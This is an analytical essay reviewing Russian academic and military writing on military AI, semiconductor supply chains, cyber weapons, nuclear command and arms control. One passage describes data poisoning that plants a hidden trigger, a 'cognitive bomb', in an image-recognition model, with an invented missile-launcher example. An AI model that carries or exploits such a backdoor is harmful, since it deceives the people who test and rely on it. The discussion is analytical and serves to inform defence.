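Danilin (2025) returned to the subject in *Economic security of digital technologies*, published in the first Pathways issue of that year. He attributes the growing risks in the semiconductor industry more to globalisation, which concentrated skills and factories in a few places, than to new technologies such as AI. For example, one Taiwanese company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. A country can therefore lose its supply because of an event abroad that it cannot control, such as a pandemic or a dispute between other countries.

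Governments responded by treating chips as a security matter. Danilin argues that their attempts to reduce their own exposure increased the potential for conflict, to the point where countries used technologies and supply chains as weapons. He thinks that in the long run this disrupts the normal business of an industry on which global development depends. His argument resembles the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another.

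Chips also matter for the control of military AI. Some researchers have proposed limiting AI by counting chips because, unlike software, they are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. That concentration also lets states use supply chains as weapons, so a rival may see a safety measure as an embargo. Counting advanced chips would also miss some military AI. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of them, but a program that recognises missile launchers in satellite pictures could run on much less computing power.

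### The 2025 articles on weaponization

Danilin's semiconductor article belongs to the issue's opening section on weaponization, which, according to IMEMO, also takes in AI and cybersecurity. The journal's IMEMO author index does not sort the issue by section, but four other articles fit that description:

- Arutyun Avetisyan and Andrey Belevantsev, "Ensuring cybersecurity in the AI era: problems, methods, and institutionalization"
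- Vadim Kozyulin, "Militarization of digital technologies and artificial intelligence: legal challenges and regulatory prospects"
- Aleksandr Naumov and Anastasia Naumova, on the role of digital platforms in "color revolutions", with Armenia as the case
- Konstantin Pantserev, "Strategic communication and psychological warfare: on weaponization of digital platforms"

According to IMEMO's outline, the next issue, from December 2025, has no section on AI or cyber conflict, so the earlier section did not start a regular series.

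Avetisyan and Belevantsev are computer scientists at the Academy's Institute for System Programming, an unusual background for contributors to a journal of peace and conflict studies. Their subject bears directly on Sebekin's concern about availability. When he wrote, a skilled person usually needed a long time to find a serious flaw in well-known software. AI models now do much of this work, so more people can find such flaws, which strengthens the case against trying to stop cyber weapons from spreading. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but only users who install the repairs are protected.

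Kozyulin deals most directly with military AI. He argues that civilian and dual-use technologies are becoming instruments of "hybrid" conflict, which blurs the legal line between peaceful and military use. His cases are the exploding devices in Lebanon, the Israeli systems "Lavender" and "Gospel", and the American platform "COMPASS". He also discusses who is responsible for what autonomous systems do, and calls for flexible and transparent legal mechanisms. PIR Center's *Hacking the Future* covers similar topics and finds that no universal standards govern the military use of digital technology.

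The Lebanese case fits the argument about civilian technology well, but it has little to do with AI. In September 2024, thousands of pagers and hand-held radios belonging to Hezbollah members exploded. Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. This supply-chain sabotage is closer to Danilin's subject than to autonomous weapons.

The Israeli systems are better evidence. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender marks people. The Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and was wrong about a tenth of the time. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its analysts check each target.

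Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each strike. This affects which of the forums Kozyulin surveys could address it. The talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, concern lethal autonomous weapons, so any rule they produce might not cover a program that only recommends targets. REAIM, a series of international meetings on responsible military AI, has a wider scope but produces only voluntary commitments. An officer could satisfy a rule that merely requires human approval by approving a recommendation after a few seconds, which may involve very little judgement.

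Naumov and Naumova study the 2018 protests that brought down Armenia's government. Such uprisings, especially in former Soviet republics, are commonly called "color revolutions", and Russian officials often describe them as the work of foreign powers. Digital platforms help protesters organise, but that alone does not show that a foreign government directed the protests. Calling platforms weapons can make foreign direction seem to follow from their use.

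### Does public support protect against hostile messages?

Pantserev (2025), of St Petersburg State University, shares the concern with destabilisation but argues in *Strategic communication and psychological warfare* that no technology can fully protect citizens from "toxic content". He writes that blocking Western social media solved only part of Russia's problem, because people now rely mainly on messengers, where a dozen new channels or groups can quickly replace one that the authorities close. He concludes that the most effective long-term defence is to ensure that the population supports the government's policy.

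To illustrate this conclusion he combines a reading of political discourse with topic modelling of posts from communities on VKontakte (VK), Russia's largest social network. Topic modelling is a statistical method for sorting large collections of text. The software counts which words tend to occur in the same posts and groups them into "topics". A researcher then reads the word lists and gives each topic a name. In the most common version, every post is a mixture of topics, and the chance that a given word appears in it is

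P(word in post) = Σ P(word in topic) × P(topic in post),

where the sum runs over all the topics. Suppose a post is 70% about the economy and 30% about the war. If "factory" makes up 2% of the words in the first topic and 0.1% in the second, it should make up 1.43% of the words in the post. The software adjusts the topics and mixtures until the predicted word counts resemble the real ones.

Pantserev uses the method to find "stable narratives". His abstract describes the sample only as a large amount of data from VK communities, without giving the number of posts, the names of the communities or the dates. These omissions matter because political communities attract different people from fishing communities, and a sample from before February 2022 would look very different from a later one.

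VK is a reasonable source for studying how ordinary Russians feel about the invasion of Ukraine, and Karalis (2023), in *Social media analysis disrupts Russian digital narratives*, calls such platforms invaluable for this purpose. But posts there probably overstate support for the government. Since March 2022 Russians have risked prosecution for "discrediting" the armed forces, and companies close to the state control VK, so people who oppose the war have good reason to keep quiet there.

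Even a perfect sample would not establish Pantserev's conclusion that support for the government makes hostile messages less effective. Topic modelling is much better at showing what people write about than what they think of it. "The mobilisation was necessary" and "The mobilisation was a disaster" contain nearly the same words and could easily be assigned to the same topic. Pantserev's reading of the texts may correct some of this, but his conclusion is about cause and effect. To test it, a researcher would have to measure people's support first, expose them to the messages, and then see whether supporters changed their minds less than others.

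The advice also risks being circular, because people who support a government are, almost by definition, people its opponents have not persuaded. It is not necessarily wrong, but it leaves open how a government should win support. Governing better and producing more propaganda of its own would have very different effects on how much citizens trust what they read.

Pantserev's point about blocking is more convincing, because opening a new channel takes less effort than finding and closing one. The Russian authorities seem to have reached a different conclusion. In August 2025, the month the issue was printed, they began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram while promoting a Russian messenger, MAX. If people move to a messenger that the state can supervise, closing channels becomes much easier, and his objection to blocking is somewhat weaker.

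## How the journals compare with other Russian writing on military AI

IMEMO's specialists have written more about AI and nuclear weapons for other publishers than for the institute's own journals. Pavel Karasev and Dmitry Stefanovich both published in *Russia in Global Affairs*, a Moscow foreign-policy journal with an English edition, and Stefanovich and Natalia Romashkina wrote a chapter on military AI for a yearbook. Most Russian authors agree that AI could be dangerous, but they differ on why it would weaken strategic stability, how far it should be used in nuclear command and control, and whether governments can limit it by agreement.

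### IMEMO's researchers outside the journals

Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, thinks AI could strengthen or weaken stability. If AI improved the analysis of sensor data, a country that plans to launch on warning, as he says Russia does, would be less likely to launch missiles in response to a false alarm. But underwater drones could weaken stability if they were able to find missile submarines, which an attacker has so far had little hope of destroying.

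He also warns that an enemy could attack the AI itself. Small changes to a picture can make an image-recognition program misread it. Tampering with the training data could plant what Karasev calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden flaw that makes the program respond to a particular pattern in a way the attacker chose. To take an invented example, a program trained on doctored pictures might ignore any missile launcher with a certain mark on its roof, and tests without that mark would not reveal the flaw.

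Isolation and age have partly protected nuclear command systems. Karasev cites a 2016 U.S. government audit that found 53-year-old equipment still in use, including in the control of intercontinental missiles. Few hackers know such machines, but modernisation replaces them with more familiar ones. Isolated systems can also be breached, as when attackers got the Stuxnet program into Iran's closed nuclear facilities, probably on a removable drive.

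Karasev infers that a small country, or even a non-state group, could upset the balance between the nuclear powers. The small country seems more plausible, because he cites an estimate by the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab that Stuxnet cost about $100 million to develop, which is far less than a missile force costs but more than most criminal gangs could afford.

Karasev doubts that broad agreements will come soon. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added "intrusion software" to their control lists. In 2017 they exempted information exchanged to report software flaws or respond to attacks. Karasev thinks the exemptions open a semi-legal route for spreading cyber weapons, though without them the rule would also have hindered people who fix flaws.

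He therefore recommends that Russia and the United States start with third-party threats to their nuclear command systems and missile defences. Their presidents issued a joint statement on confidence-building in this field in 2013, although the two countries had not agreed on terminology. The proposal is practical because neither side would have to give up a weapon. But the two governments could hardly protect these systems together without revealing something about how they work.

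*Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025) sorts new military technologies by what they do. *Support* technologies, such as supercomputers and satellites, help armed forces design, plan and aim. For example, a supercomputer can help a country maintain its warheads without test explosions. *Combat* technologies, such as engines for hypersonic missiles, go into the weapons themselves. *Universal* technologies, which include machine learning and heat-resistant materials, have uses across many systems.

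Stefanovich writes that no technology is strictly stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on the scenario and on how the opponent reacts. Missiles that are harder to intercept might let a country cover its targets with fewer of them and accept a smaller arsenal, or might equally frighten its opponent into building more. The division therefore does not predict which technologies are dangerous.

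Stefanovich proposes modest remedies. Governments could state unilaterally what they consider acceptable and what would lead to rapid escalation. Experts could write a shared glossary, as the UN's disarmament research institute did for space security, and study each other's fears in good faith. Governments could also explain the chain of decisions between an operator and a weapon. These measures have the advantage of not requiring software inspections, but a rival would have to take most of them on trust. Stefanovich calls unilateral statements "far from ideal", though perhaps good enough as first steps.

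He is harsher about American calls for "meaningful human control" over AI in nuclear command, which he finds "rather cynical" because the U.S. military wants AI there too. The charge is weak because a government can use AI to process warning data and still insist that a person decides whether to launch. A footnote in the article contains a better objection. People approved the targets that Israel's Lavender system suggested, so human approval may not amount to much control.

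Stefanovich had made a similar point about Russia in an earlier article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He worried that officers might come to judge a situation solely by a machine's conclusions. He also discussed Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike. He wrote that a human always remains in its chain of decisions, but that full automation is technically feasible and could be considered again if strategic stability deteriorated rapidly.

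In their chapter in Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues' *Strategic Review 2025* (2026), he and Romashkina write that AI could help Russia's nuclear forces improve missile warning, make command systems more resilient, plan strikes and patrol routes, and run logistics more efficiently. They think the greatest strategic threat may come from AI that finds nuclear weapons in real time. An attacker would also need weapons that could reach the most remote launchers quickly.

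Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bombers and Israel's strikes on Iran the same year suggested to them that an attacker can meet this second condition by activating remotely controlled weapons close to the target. Russian authors had already raised the concern that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces, according to Oleg Shakirov's 2023 review of their work for the European Leadership Network, a London research group. Hiding weapons near the target works best when the target is stationary, because to catch a moving launcher the attacker would have to hide drones near a position it did not yet know.

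Romashkina and Stefanovich quote the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, who said in 2024 that replacing humans in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently inappropriate". The word "currently" leaves room for that position to change. They also expect AI to help deliver launch orders under any conditions. That could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain, but a fault or an intruder in such a system would be extremely dangerous.

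The yearbook's Russian preface states that traditional methods of arms control obviously do not work for AI, but that governments could discuss limits on its use in commanding nuclear forces. Arbatov, who edited the yearbook, had argued in MEMO in 2020 that negotiators could cope with new weapons whenever governments wanted an agreement. The two positions are compatible if treaties limit the missiles and governments address the AI software through talks.

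### Uncertainty as the source of danger

Igor Istomin of MGIMO argues in *Innovation Mirage* (2020) that new weapons are dangerous mainly because they make governments disagree about who is stronger. The weaker side is encouraged to hope that quality will make up for numbers, while others come to believe that they must act before an opportunity closes. Istomin shares most analysts' concern about new weapons but disagrees with them about the reason, because he thinks a weapon's specific features matter little. He offers his account as an alternative to offence-defence theory, which holds that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending.

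The earlier invented example of 100 launchers shows how such a disagreement could matter. Suppose the attacker believes its software would let it destroy 95, while the victim believes it would lose only 60. With the same missile defence, the attacker expects four warheads in return and the victim expects to deliver 32. The attacker may then make threats that the victim sees no reason to take seriously. If they agreed on either number, one of them would probably back down.

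Istomin tests the theory on European wars from the late eighteenth to the mid-twentieth century and on superpower crises during the Cold War. He finds that significant technological change preceded every large-scale clash and that peace coincided with stagnation. The claim about peace is hard to accept because Europe's great powers did not fight each other between 1871 and 1914, a period that brought smokeless powder, the machine gun and the modern battleship. Also, important inventions were so frequent after 1800 that a historian could find one before almost any war.

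The mechanism is still plausible. If disagreement about strength is the problem, exchanging information could help even when nobody can limit the technology. In 2020, Istomin was somewhat reassured that the new weapons were at different stages of development, because he thinks the risk rises sharply when several uncertainties overlap. That reassurance is weaker now that armies have used hypersonic missiles, huge numbers of drones and AI targeting software in the same few years.

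Nadibaidze and Miotto also emphasise beliefs, but they study what officials say instead of how wars began. They compared official American statements on military AI from 2014 to 2023 with Russian ones from 2017 to 2023, and concluded that each side had come to portray the other's AI as a threat, in a climate of distrust and competition. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what officials believe, because officials may also portray a rival as a threat to justify a budget.

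### Law and regulation

Vadim Kozyulin, a former PIR Center researcher, has approached the subject through legal and doctrinal distinctions. Karasev quotes a 2018 article in which Kozyulin wrote that machine learning and autonomy let armed forces use nuclear weapons for tactical missions and non-strategic weapons for strategic ones. If so, rules that cover only strategic weapons would miss some of the weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. In Pathways in 2025, Kozyulin proposed flexible legal mechanisms in response. The PIR Center has also pointed out the lack of universal standards.

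Russian diplomats have been less enthusiastic. According to Karasev, the head of the Russian delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons doubted in 2018 that the talks could get much further without working examples of such weapons or agreed definitions. The point about definitions is still partly valid. Waiting for working examples is riskier, because armies may already depend on these weapons by the time they exist.

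### What officers write in *Military Thought*

*Military Thought* (*Voennaya mysl'*) is the Russian Defence Ministry's journal of military theory, and its authors are mainly officers and military scholars. Many of its articles appear in Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), which compares Russian and Chinese debates. For the Russian half, Puranen and Kukkola searched a database of military and security periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024 and added articles from foreign-policy journals. They grouped the references to AI by theme and reduced the themes to seven "core assumptions":

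- AI will take on more of the work of command.
- Robots will spread through every kind of warfare.
- AI can give a weaker side a cheap answer to a stronger one.
- Superiority in information decides wars.
- AI changes the quality of military power.
- AI affects strategic stability and deterrence.
- A great power's sovereignty depends on controlling its own information technology.

None of the seven is about agreements to limit AI. Russian authors recognise the risk of an arms race but, according to Puranen and Kukkola, consider military AI essential because falling behind would threaten the country's security. This is the clearest difference from the IMEMO authors, who devote much of their writing to ways to reduce the danger.

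The two groups are closer on strategic stability. The military authors think that AI could help an enemy destroy Russia's leadership or its nuclear forces, but could also strengthen Russian deterrence. They mostly expect it to support human commanders, whereas many Chinese authors foresee people and machines forming a "hybrid intelligence". Several contributors to *Military Thought* suggest that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times as effective. This multiplier means little without a definition of effectiveness, since a missile that already hits half the time cannot hit five times as often. Others are more cautious, and expect autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years to develop.

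The seven assumptions are a helpful overview, but Puranen and Kukkola do not report how many articles support each one, so it is hard to tell a consensus from a vocal minority. They also cite sources from outside the stated period, such as a 2001 PIR Center book for the claim that AI will shorten wars.

Compared with this literature, MEMO and Pathways have the most to offer on arms control and law, and the least on nuclear command:

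| Author or outlet | Effect on strategic stability | Role in nuclear command | Limits by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | Cheap autonomous weapons could upset the military balance | No article found | Possible, if nuclear arms control survives (Arbatov) |
| Pathways | Little direct discussion | No article found | Flexible legal rules for AI; limits on the use of cyber weapons |
| Karasev | Could go either way | Useful for warning, but open to manipulation | Start with Russia and the United States |
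| Romashkina and Stefanovich | Could go either way | Supports commanders; humans decide on nuclear use | Dialogue and confidence-building |
| *Military Thought* | Threatens deterrence and can strengthen it | Supports commanders | Matters less than keeping up with rivals |

### Citations and influence

Other scholars seem to make little use of the two journals on this subject. Puranen and Kukkola cite neither. Their choice of database may partly explain this, but they do cite Romashkina and Konstantin Pantserev, who have both written for IMEMO's journals. The articles they cite appeared in the journal of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences. Nadibaidze and Miotto cite Arbatov and Dvorkin's 2011 article in MEMO, which is about strategic stability, not AI. They apparently cite nothing from Pathways.

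More surprisingly, none of the yearbook chapter's 43 footnotes refers to either journal. Romashkina and Stefanovich, who wrote the chapter, work at IMEMO, and by the time they published it, MEMO had printed Sharikov's article on autonomous weapons and Pathways had printed Kozyulin's on military AI. One footnote cites *Military Thought*, and many of the others cite news sites. The news sites may be more up to date, but nothing in the footnotes suggests that the journals shape how the institute's own specialists write about AI.

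No case turned up of an official citing an article from either journal, or of a government proposal that first appeared in one. Either would be good evidence of political influence. Some of the other Russian writing does have ties to the state. Bogdanov and colleagues produced their yearbook jointly with MGIMO, which belongs to the foreign ministry, in a print run of 300 copies. The Russian Science Foundation, a state body, funded both articles in *Russia in Global Affairs*. These ties show that the state pays for such research, but not that officials act on it.

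Ideas can also pass from the government to scholars. Romashkina and Stefanovich take their account of who decides on nuclear use from a general and a presidential decree. When a scholar's position resembles the government's, the scholar may have followed the government. Researchers may also advise officials in private, which footnotes would not show.

### The war in Ukraine and the limits on authors

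Before 2022, according to Puranen and Kukkola, Russian theorists increasingly thought that information and psychological pressure could achieve what had once required armed force. The invasion of Ukraine turned their attention back, at least for a time, to winning large conventional wars.

The war also gave authors examples. In 2020 Karasev complained that there were almost no specific cases of military AI to study. The 2026 chapter gives many, including a small computer that helps Ukrainian drones find their targets when jamming cuts off satellite navigation, and Project Maven, an American program for analysing drone video that the chapter describes as being tested in Ukraine.

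The chapter calls the invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation" and refers to "liberated territories", as Russian officials do. It gives the Gaza health ministry's casualty figures when it criticises Israel's targeting software, but gives none for civilians in Ukraine. Since March 2022, Russian law has threatened long prison terms for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. That could explain the difference, but so could agreement with the government, and the text alone doesn't show which.

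Before the war, Karasev criticised Russian policy on AI more directly than either Stefanovich's 2025 article or the 2026 chapter does. He called it "a significant step backward" that several leading states, including Russia, had refused to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons. Three texts are too few to establish a trend, and no documented case was found of anyone blocking or altering an article on AI in MEMO or Pathways.

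Military secrecy is a better-documented constraint. Karasev writes that secrecy makes it difficult to assess how vulnerable nuclear command systems are, and this affects American researchers as well. Sometimes very little evidence is public. One of the few Russian experiments that Stefanovich could describe involved a neural network meant to predict when parts of nuclear missile systems would wear out, which the researchers tested on air conditioners.
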